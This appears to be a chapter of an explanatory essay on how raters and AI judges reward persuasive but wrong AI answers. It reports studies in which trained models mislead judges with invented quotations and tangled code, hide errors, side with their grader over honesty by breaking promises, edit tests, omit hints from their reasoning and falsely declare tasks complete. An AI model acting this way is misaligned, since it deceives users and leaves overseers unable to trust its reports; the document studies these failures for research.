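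A trusting rater does no better in this example. If the rater assumes that silence means success 90% of the time, the agent can get 4.5 points of credit without trying to install NumPy. No level of trust makes the quiet installation the highest-rated choice, because skipping the installation produces the same silence without the risk of a visible error.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur when the highest-rated behaviour and the best behaviour differ, provided the same events always look the same to the rater. The core of the argument is an identity:

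apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

Moving from the best behaviour to the highest-rated one raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so the apparent value minus the true value increases. This can happen only if the rater overestimates the work more or underestimates it less.

When answers are either right or wrong and the rater is always certain, the average overestimate is the share of answers wrongly passed, and the average underestimate is the share wrongly rejected. So if training raises approval but leaves accuracy unchanged, judges are passing more wrong answers, rejecting fewer right ones, or both.

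Developers could in principle correct for what raters can't see. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training missed the best behaviour in all four of their test cases, and the corrected version found it in three, once by luck. In the remaining case, the agent still hid its errors. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the ratings don't contain enough information to work out a separate reward for each. The correction would be even harder with real people, because a developer would have to know what each rater believes about the unseen work.

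The proof applies to training that finds the highest-rated behaviour. Experiments with people are needed to determine how often real training does this and how far ratings then depart from quality.

### An experiment with time-limited judges

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks and had people judge the models' answers from before and after training.

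In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages came from the QuALITY collection and averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which would take most people around fifteen minutes to read. In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs for difficult problems from the APPS collection, with an average of 34 tests per problem.

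The researchers used two reward models for the reading task, in separate training runs. A task-specific model predicted whether people would accept an argument for an answer, and a general one predicted which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. For programming they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. In a pilot study, judges had relied on two or three simple tests of their own. This crude reward matched the judges' verdicts (correlation 0.59) almost as well as the judges matched one another (0.63).

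Thirty-five experienced readers judged the reading answers and had the passage but only three minutes for each answer. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs and had ten minutes to test each one on inputs they chose. Judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the model wrote an answer before or after RLHF.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
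|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Miss rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings while accuracy hardly changed. The judges' miss rate, which Wen and colleagues call the false positive rate, rose by 24.1 percentage points in reading with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points in programming. Their summary gives these figures as percentages, but judges actually accepted about 60% more of the wrong answers than before in both settings. They calculated the miss rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise.

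With the task-specific reward, judges were wrong on 58.5% of the reading answers, worse than if they had tossed a coin. With the general reward, accuracy fell by 1.8 points, while the judges' error rate rose by 7.4 points and approval rose by 9.4. These published figures imply that false passes increased by about 9 points as a share of all answers, while false rejections fell by about 2. Both changes are in the direction that Lang and colleagues' identity allows, but the rise in false passes accounts for nearly all of the extra approval.

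The models' wrong answers became more convincing after training. Before training, a model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and it backed them with invented quotations and statistics that judges found authoritative. One judge accepted a wrong answer because of figures the model had made up.

After training, incorrect programs also had fewer separate helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges gave up trying to read them and relied on tests, which the programs tended to pass. In one case, the earlier model had put its mistake in a short function where judges could easily find it. The trained model's program for the same problem passed fewer of the benchmark's tests (26.8%, compared with 58.3%) but passed every test the judge wrote.

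Wen and colleagues checked several other explanations. Judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort. The result did not depend on a few gullible people, since most judges' error rates rose in every setting. When the researchers rewarded models for being right instead, accuracy improved and the miss rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

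They also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. Their detector was almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but its accuracy was close to chance on this model. A developer who spot-checked the trained model's answers might do no better, because they are also a human judge with limited time.

### The stories missing from training

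Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard practice, not designed to produce deception. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll read the code, repeated part of the training, and challenged this claim in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025).

In the reading task, the reward models never received the story. During training, each reward model got the question, the two answers and the argument, and had to score the argument without being able to check it. The researchers had also trained the task-specific reward model without the stories, so at best it could learn what a convincing argument sounds like, not which answers were right.

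The model in training received only a small part of each story, because the software cut every passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that about 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to choose between the answers. Some of those judgments may be wrong, but GPT-4o could do the task, since it answered over 90% of the questions correctly from the full stories.

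A model in this position mostly has to guess. In Chandna and colleagues' reproduction, the model learned to choose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Its accuracy was close to 50% before and after training, as expected from guessing between two options.

On the reading task, the model had no way of finding the right answer to most questions, and the reward model had no way of recognising one. Training could therefore improve little besides persuasiveness, so the fact that accuracy did not improve doesn't show that the model learned to persuade when it could have learned to answer correctly.

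Chandna and colleagues then ran a corrected version with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the model and its reward model. Llama 2 could not process inputs that long, so they replaced it with the newer Llama 3.1. They also changed the prompts to have the model reason before choosing an answer, instead of justifying its choice afterwards, and to instruct the reward model not to trust unverified quotations. Accuracy rose from below 50% to about 70% as the reward increased, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had slipped as the reward increased.

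Several things had changed at once, so Chandna and colleagues ran one more version, with the new model and prompts but without the full stories. Accuracy stayed near chance, which shows that the stories were responsible for most of the improvement. But the original pattern was absent even without the full stories, so it may depend on the older model or the original prompts. The researchers did not have the computing time to find out which.

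Chandna and colleagues counted a model as reward hacking only if its reward rose while its accuracy fell. By that standard, a model that earned more reward while its accuracy stayed flat would not count, even if its arguments had become more persuasive. Measuring that persuasiveness would take human judges, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also retrained in only one of the three settings. Their corrected run shows that RLHF can greatly improve accuracy on this task when the information is available. About 30% of the answers were still wrong, however, and the run doesn't show how many of those would have fooled people.

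The programming result is less affected. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The reward for passing two simple tests was deliberately weak, and the paper disclosed this.

### How much of the result survives

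Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were intentional. They withheld the story to imitate human raters, who often don't have time to check a long document. Earlier research on supervising AI had also used judges who could not read the whole text. They pointed out that they had never rewarded or requested deception, and that widely used training software commonly cuts inputs short. They accepted that the line between intended and unintended deception is open to debate.

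Their defence of the reward model is reasonable up to a point. Companies do train on ratings from people who have not checked the facts, and Lang and colleagues' theory covers this situation. But a reward model without the story has even less to check an answer against than a hurried reader does. Wen and colleagues' own judges had the passage and could look up a quotation. Chandna and colleagues note that judges in the earlier research had other help, including opposing arguments and a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine. The paper also did not mention that the stories had been withheld.

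The reply is weaker on the shortened stories. A rater's lack of time doesn't justify shortening the text the model receives. A company that wanted a model to answer questions about documents would make sure the model received them, and would probably treat any failure to do so as a bug.

The human results still describe what happened, and nobody has disputed the measurements. After the models were trained against a reward that could not check the facts, people accepted their wrong answers much more often, even though these people had the passage and their judgments had not been used in training. Like Moya and colleagues' experiment with copied hints, the results show what training can produce but not how often it does.

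Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say it has happened in products trained on user feedback. The theory helps explain why their corrected run turned out differently. In the installer example, the agent could have shown its errors but received more reward by hiding them, because the rater could not find out. Once the reward model was given the story, true answers became easier to recognise, and persuasive but false answers lost much of their advantage.

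A judge who lacks the facts can therefore reward answers for being persuasive, and training a model on those judgments can make its answers harder for people to check. The size of this effect under good training practice is unknown. Neither side of the dispute has run the experiment needed to measure it, which would require a model with the information to answer correctly, a reward model trained on careful ratings, and a new group of human judges.

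### Training and beliefs about the grader

None of this requires a model to know who is judging it. Training could make arguments more convincing because convincing arguments scored well. A more capable model might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, even when it knows that users or developers want something else. The grader here is the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o3 for this behaviour in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

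It is hard to observe whether a model follows the grader or the developers' wishes, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore had to make the two conflict. They changed what the model believed by training it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. They didn't simply state a conflict in the prompt because a capable model might not believe it, or might recognise a test.

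They made two copies of the same model. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. For the other copy they swapped the two preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted and never showed an AI acting on it, so that the model could not simply imitate an example. Both copies then did the same task, and the researchers compared how often each one chose to finish the task at the expense of honesty:

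gap = rate when the grader favours the behaviour − rate when the grader opposes it

A gap of zero means swapping the preferences made no difference. A positive gap means the model sided with the grader, and a negative gap means it sided with the other party.

The documents also had to describe a party whose preference conflicted with the grader's. In early trials they described only one party's preference, and models assumed that others shared it. A model that learns only that graders like a certain style of code may adopt that style because it infers that users like it too.

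In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a particular file-editing tool, but could finish its programming task only by using it. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of o3 from early and late in one reinforcement learning run:

| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
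| Early version broke its promise | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version broke its promise | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before training on any of the documents. The documents about a grader that rewards finishing therefore changed little, while those about a grader that rewards honesty had a large effect. The late version was able to keep its promise, and mostly did when it had been trained to expect that honesty would score well. A second test, in which a model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar result, with a small gap early in training and a large one later.

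The researchers found the same trend with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whether the documents contrasted the grader's preferences with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents contrasted two of those other parties instead, the gap between them changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing documents of any kind. The trend was clear on some tasks and weak or uncertain on others.

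Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to models known to have cheated. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on programming tasks until it learned to edit the tests. When choosing between two ways of writing lists, the trained model had an average gap of 86 points in favour of the grader, compared with 33 for the original model. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the model seems to have learned something broader than how to edit them. A growing tendency to follow the grader might also help explain why reasoning training made models cheat more in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests.

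This experiment differs from Wen and colleagues' in two ways. It used an automated scorer instead of human judges, so it does not measure whether training made wrong answers more convincing to people. It also measures why a model made its choice, which Wen and colleagues did not examine. The reason matters because a model that behaves honestly only when it expects honesty to score well would pass any honesty test it recognised as one, but might not behave honestly elsewhere.

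It is uncertain how far this applies to models in use. Højmark and colleagues studied a single training run and tested versions that had received no safety training, so the released o3 may have behaved differently. Training on the documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways. Most of the tasks were short. The method also took a lot of adjustment before it gave reliable results, so a small gap in another model could mean that it does not follow its grader, or only that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

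## Explanations that persuade whether or not they are right

In Wen and colleagues' study, judges accepted more wrong answers after training had made the models' arguments more convincing. Even without this training, an explanation can help a wrong answer pass, because language models routinely give fluent reasons for their answers, right or wrong.

An explanation can be wrong because it gives bad reasons for a claim about the world, such as a false population figure in support of an answer about Brazil, or because it misreports how the model reached its answer. For example, a model might pick an option because the user hinted at it, then justify the choice with a calculation and never mention the hint. Even if the calculation is sound, it is not why the model chose that option.

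A reader who knows the subject, or looks it up, can catch bad reasons. It is harder to catch an explanation that misreports how the model reached its answer, because the text alone contains no evidence of what happened inside the model. Many users do not make this distinction. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. Nine took its explanations as more or less accurate accounts of how it reached its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected that idea.

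### Accepting more answers and judging them better

Explanations can make a reader more likely to accept an answer without making the reader better at judging whether it is right. Suppose a reader sees 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and accepts 60 of the right and 50 of the wrong. The reader has judged 110 of the 200 correctly, by accepting 60 right answers and rejecting 50 wrong ones. Now suppose each answer comes with an explanation, and the reader accepts 75 of the right and 65 of the wrong. The total is still 110, because the reader accepts 15 more right answers but also 15 more wrong ones.

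Whether this does harm depends on how often the AI is right. With the same acceptance rates, the reader's share of correct judgments would be:

| AI answers that are right | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 39% |
| 50% | 55% | 55% |
| 90% | 59% | 71% |

When an AI is usually right, persuasive explanations make the reader's decisions more accurate overall, even though the miss rate has risen from 50% to 65%. A developer who measured only accuracy would see an improvement. To find out whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, researchers have to measure how often people accept each kind and see whether the gap grows. In this example the gap stays at 10 points.

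### Exam problems that readers could not solve

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) measured both rates among people judging answers they mostly could not check. The problems were mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants were high-school graduates recruited online, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

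Each participant judged eight answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four were drawn at random. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment on top of their base pay. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups, and each person saw only one kind of explanation.

One group saw only the answer. A second also saw R1's reasoning trace, the text it generated before answering. A third saw a summary of that trace, which is closer to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users. A fourth saw an argument for the answer that another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards. The fifth saw V3's arguments both for and against the answer, also written afterwards.

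| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided, after-the-fact arguments make people accept more answers, whether right or wrong, and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support only part of this. The one-sided arguments did raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Summaries raised acceptance of right answers and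 lowered acceptance of wrong ones. All four kinds of explanation widened the gap between the two rates, and traces widened it as much as the two-sided arguments did.

People who read the two-sided arguments accepted the fewest wrong answers. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% amounts to about seven judgments. If the judgments were independent, chance would produce a difference at least that large about three times in ten. The 3.8-point increase with one-sided arguments is even weaker evidence of an effect.

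*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites fact-checking research in which people were less likely to follow a model's mistakes when they were shown evidence both for and against a claim.

Participants were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. When participants said a reasoning trace helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgments were correct. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 36% of answers and were correct 67% of the time. Unhelpful traces tended to accompany wrong answers, so a confusing trace may have been a useful warning. Rewriting traces to make them easier to follow could remove that warning.

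### Sources, contradictions and logic problems

Kim and colleagues tested explanations on a larger scale, with 308 people in the United States. They chose 12 factual questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, and prepared right and wrong answers to them. Each answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the AI.

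| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people guess wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, but the reduction was much smaller when an explanation accompanied the sources.

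Explanations also made people less inclined to investigate. Participants said they would ask a follow-up question 65% of the time after a wrong answer with nothing attached, but 28% of the time when the wrong answer came with an explanation.

Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not, but the people who opened one may have been more careful to begin with. The sources in this experiment were also real and mostly accurate, which is not always true in practice.

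Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the answer that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, a share of roughly half. Participants needed no outside information to see the problem, but they still agreed with the contradictory explanations 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the consistent ones.

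Explanations seem more useful when readers can easily compare them with the material. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen and colleagues, including one that used logic questions from the American law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%, while those who also read a language model's explanations scored 72.5%, higher than the AI's own 60%.

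On visual puzzles, the same kind of explanation had no such benefit. People who read one caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the model's estimated chance of being right. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, with only 20 people in each group. The results may differ between tasks because a reader can return to a logic passage and check whether it contains the flaw the explanation describes, while turning a verbal description back into a visual pattern takes more work. But the tasks, models and styles of explanation all differed between the experiments, so ease of checking is only a plausible reason.

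### Screening applications to MIT Solve

In many decisions, no source can settle what is right. Jacqueline Lane of Harvard Business School and her colleagues studied one such case with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects that address social problems. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 other screeners assessed 48 proposals submitted to a 2024 competition on health equity. Some worked without AI, while others saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, with or without a written rationale.

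In *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those without it. They followed the AI 12 points more often on subjective criteria when it gave a written rationale, but the rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria. Experts and non-experts behaved similarly. Mouse movements showed that screeners who engaged more deeply with the AI's objective reasons for failing a proposal overrode it more often, especially when they had the rationale. This fits the idea that explanations do less harm when people can and do check them.

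Greater compliance would have improved the screeners' decisions if the AI had been right. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that a newer version of the research compared those decisions with an independent expert panel's. Recommendations without a rationale improved the decisions. Adding the rationale made screeners follow the AI more but did not improve their decisions, largely because they rejected more proposals that the panel would have advanced. An earlier analysis of the same experiment found that both kinds of AI help beat unaided screening, so the effect on quality is less settled than the effect on compliance. The panel's decisions are also judgments and do not establish which projects would have succeeded.

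*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar pattern in a large experiment. Written explanations made people rely somewhat more on the AI's predictions, but however persuasive the explanation was, their decisions were about as accurate as when they saw only the predictions.

### AI judges that can see the evidence

Developers increasingly use AI judges to check answers, and these judges also read the explanations. A judge that can examine the evidence itself should be harder to sway. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 models that can process both images and text. Each judge saw an image, such as a chart or a medical scan, and had to decide whether a proposed answer to a question about it was right.

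The answers came from GPT-5.4 mini, which got 84 questions right and 96 wrong. The researchers kept the images and answers fixed and varied only the explanations, all written by the same model. Each explanation was a plain justification written after the answer, step-by-step reasoning written together with the answer, or an argument that used one of 41 persuasion techniques.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
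|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The judges' average miss rate rose from about 58% to about 70%. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, because they also rejected fewer right answers. Deliberate persuasion worked no better than a plain justification, and the techniques that sounded most persuasive were no more effective than the rest.

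Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell answers apart from its readiness to accept them. Let R_wrong be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and R_right the share of right answers that it rejects. The two measures are

discriminability: d′ = z(R_wrong) − z(R_right)

criterion: c = ½ [z(R_wrong) + z(R_right)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and smaller shares become negative. A judge that rejects right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of zero. A lower c means the judge accepts answers more readily.

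Based on the average rates in the table, a plain justification raises discriminability (d′) slightly, from 0.54 to 0.61, but lowers the criterion (c) from −0.46 to −0.84. When the researchers calculated both measures for each judge, the criterion again shifted clearly towards acceptance on average, while discriminability showed no clear change.

Two control explanations showed that the judges were not simply impressed by longer responses. Text that resembled an explanation but mentioned nothing specific to the question made them slightly less willing to accept an answer. Reasoning taken from a different question in the same field made all 14 judges less willing, and their rejection of right answers rose by 30.7 points. To persuade the judges, an explanation had to support the answer in question, but it did not have to match the image.

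Plausible explanations often led judges to accept answers they had firmly rejected. Of the answers a judge called "definitely incorrect" when shown no explanation, it accepted 36–39% when they came with a plausible explanation and 10% when they came with the generic text. Telling judges to be cautious, or making them solve the question first, gave limited and inconsistent protection.

The effect varied widely. Seeing explanations lowered the share of wrong answers that open-weight judges rejected by about 20 percentage points. The share fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary judges, but rose for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though it showed the usual shift towards accepting answers on a separate set of questions. The study did not include the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models, so it cannot show how susceptible the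 leading judges of late 2026 are.

### Agents that report success

Judging an agent's work is harder than judging one answer, because the judge has to compare what the agent wrote with what happened on the screen. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 AI judges using 1,019 runs in which agents followed instructions on websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled their disagreements. The agents had succeeded in 43% of runs. Each judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, saw the last five screenshots, and decided whether the agent had completed the task.

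Every judge's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task, which accounted for two thirds of all the judges' errors. In many of the hardest cases, the agent had failed but ended by declaring success.

| Judge | Miss rate, all runs | Miss rate, hard runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 83% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 54% | 98% |

The hard runs are 284 cases drawn mostly from those on which the human labellers had disagreed. On the full set, about 14% of the runs that Claude Opus 4.8 accepted were failures, compared with about 41% for Qwen3-VL-30B, a small open model. Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge overall, but judging all the runs once cost about $100, a rate that would be too expensive for training that needs millions of verdicts. A majority vote of three strong judges was only about a point more accurate than the best single judge because the three,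 like Iyengar's judges, shared many errors.

Sun and colleagues attribute the false passes to judges relying more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. When they removed the text describing the agent's reasoning and actions, accuracy fell by 7.2 points and 22.7% of verdicts changed. Changing which screenshots the judges saw moved accuracy by less than half a point and changed 5–7% of verdicts, no more than when the same judge repeated the task with some randomness in its output.

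This shows that the text strongly affects judges' accuracy, but it is only indirect evidence that the agent's claims mislead them. The judges always had at least one screenshot, so the researchers did not measure accuracy without visual evidence. Most of the loss came from removing the record of actions. Removing only the agent's reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. A more direct test would keep the run and screenshots fixed and change only the agent's closing statement, much as Cai and colleagues changed the explanation beside a fixed image. Still, judges missed more failures that were recognisable only on the screen than planning errors visible in the text, which fits Sun and colleagues' interpretation.

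### How often a coherent explanation is wrong

Experiments on persuasion often use wrong answers and explanations that researchers selected or requested. To estimate how often models produce such explanations on their own, researchers can ask them to explain their answers to difficult problems and grade the reasoning separately. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) did this with 38 models and 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one correct answer and a worked solution.

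An AI grader gave each explained response several marks. It marked a response coherent if the final answer followed from the model's reasoning. It marked the reasoning correct only if it matched the worked solution, and a response with no explanation counted as a failure. A response could therefore be coherent even if both its reasoning and its answer were wrong.

When the models were asked to explain their answers, 85.9% of responses were coherent, meaning that the answer followed from the reasoning, but only 57.9% had correct reasoning. At least 28% of responses were therefore coherent but had incorrect reasoning. Final answers were right 62.2% of the time. Even if every incoherent response had a wrong answer, 63% of the wrong answers would still have followed from the reasoning given for them. A reader who checked only for coherence would have missed most of the wrong answers.

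Akimitsu also added an irrelevant passage to each problem. The share of explained responses with correct reasoning fell substantially, to 45.9%, but coherence hardly changed, at 84.6%. The models rated these versions as easier on average, although they got more of them wrong.

These rates apply to hard problems that even the best of the 38 models often got wrong, so they would be much lower for routine questions. A valid solution that took a different route might also have failed to match the worked solution. A second AI grader agreed with the first on 97.6% of a sample, but both could have made the same mistakes. Akimitsu did not ask people to judge the responses, so the study shows how often coherent but wrong explanations occurred, not how often they would persuade anyone. Asking for an explanation raised the models' accuracy by about 6 points, so it is worth requesting one even if it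 is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

### Explanations that misreport the model's reasoning

A coherent explanation also does not show that the written steps produced the answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), demonstrated this with multiple-choice questions. The researchers gave models worked examples in which the right option was always A. On new questions, the models became more likely to choose A even when it was wrong, and they wrote plausible reasons for choosing it without mentioning the pattern.

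The longer accounts that reasoning models write can omit the same kind of influence. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, asked models the same questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. R1 also produced the reasoning traces that Palod and colleagues showed to their participants. Later models may disclose such influences more often, but in Thaman's 2026 tests, models still sometimes cheated without justifying it in their written reasoning.

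A trace that leaves out one influence is not necessarily false, and it can still contain useful reasoning. The traces in the exam experiment apparently helped people recognise right answers. But a trace can be wrong when the answer is right, and Palod and colleagues cite research, some of it their own, that found only a loose relationship between the correctness of the trace and that of the answer. A reader who treats the trace as a record of how the model worked may therefore trust a right answer for the wrong reason, or a wrong answer because the steps look familiar.

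Participants in the exam experiment could not tell a report of the model's reasoning from a justification added later. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning trace. But DeepSeek V3 wrote that argument after a different model, R1, had answered. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) found that people trusted unfaithful explanations as much as faithful ones when they saw each on its own.

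Turpin, Chen and their colleagues detected the misreporting by changing the prompt and comparing the answers. A user or judge who reads only one response can't make this comparison.

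## Failures in everyday use that nobody reports

Many people ask a chatbot one question, read the answer and leave. If the answer is wrong and they don't say so, the developer has no complaint to investigate. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) is the most direct attempt to count such cases.

Potts and Sudhof used WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users received free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations without identifying details. The first version of the study, from March 2026, covered 168,563 conversations. In 29,640 of them (18%), the user did not achieve their goal. Only 6,582 of those failures came with an overt sign of trouble, such as a correction, a complaint or a repeated request. Potts and Sudhof call the other 23,058 (78%) invisible failures.

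Users can stay silent for reasons other than accepting the answer, so 78% may not be the share of failures they missed. The figure also depends on how well an AI model recognised the failures.

### How AI models labelled the conversations

The two researchers each reviewed a sample of 100 conversations to decide what counted as a failure. They found that checking a single conversation thoroughly could take extensive research, often with AI help, so they had no large set of human judgments to compare the labels with. In the first version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling. Claude Opus 4.6 produced much the same mix of failure patterns, while GPT-5.2 applied fewer labels and left many more failures unexplained.

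The later version covers a random sample of 100,000 conversations and uses a different procedure. Three models mark events in each conversation, such as a factual error or an expression of frustration. Opus 4.6 then uses only a summary of these marks to decide whether the conversation failed and whether the user reacted. It found failures in 62,557 conversations. The user gave no sign of a problem in 79% of these, reacted in 12%, and reacted to some problems but missed others in 9%.

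The share of failures that users didn't complain about therefore hardly changed between versions, but the share of conversations that failed rose from 18% to 63%. Both versions drew on the same collection, so the rise probably comes mostly from the labelling and a broader idea of failure. The study is much better evidence about what share of failures go unreported than about how often ChatGPT failed.

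Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the failure labels in a test of 10,000 conversations, with a kappa of 0.84. This agreement makes the labels look more reliable than they are, because both models read the same summary of each conversation. When they read the conversations themselves, kappa fell to 0.62, and for the label "invisible" it was 0.46. The marks that went into the summary were also uncertain, with a kappa of only 0.49 for whether a conversation contained a factual error.

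### The most common patterns

Potts and Sudhof sort the invisible failures into eight patterns, three of which are far more common than the rest. In the most common, the "walkaway", the user stops writing before getting what they need. In a "silent mismatch", the AI gives a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user meant. In a "confidence trap", the AI confidently states something false and the user accepts it.

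One user, for example, asked which US city had the most gun murders in 2019. ChatGPT named Baltimore and cited the FBI. The user did not object and asked for the number. ChatGPT said Baltimore had 348 homicides, most of them involving guns. When the user asked about Chicago, it gave 492. The user then asked which city had the most homicides, and ChatGPT said Chicago, without mentioning that it had first named Baltimore.

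Monitoring for complaints would have missed this failure. But the user may have asked about Chicago because Baltimore seemed wrong, and the last answer at least agreed with ChatGPT's own figures. It is unclear from the transcript what the user believed at the end.

### What a user's silence shows

In 63.5% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so never replied to the answer. Among longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 54.7% in the first version and 50% in the later one. If every failure in a single-message conversation counted as invisible, the first version's figures imply that these conversations accounted for about half of all failures and about two thirds of the invisible ones.

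The 54.7% is also an unreliable estimate. Complaining about the first answer makes a conversation longer, so the longer conversations contain nearly all the complaints. Some users who left after one message would have complained if they had replied, but the data cannot show how many.

The label "invisible" covers failures that users did not notice and failures that they noticed but did not react to. Someone who recognised a bad answer might have looked elsewhere, or might not have cared enough to argue with a free service. The 78% therefore fairly describes the share of failures a developer would miss by waiting for complaints, but users may have recognised some of those failures.

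A developer could detect some of these failures without a complaint. Any chat service can record when a user stops writing, even though the walkaway counts as an invisible failure. People also leave after a good answer, so that record is a poor detector by itself, but it could help a developer choose which conversations to examine. Asking for ratings would help only partly, because users sometimes prefer flattery to accuracy.

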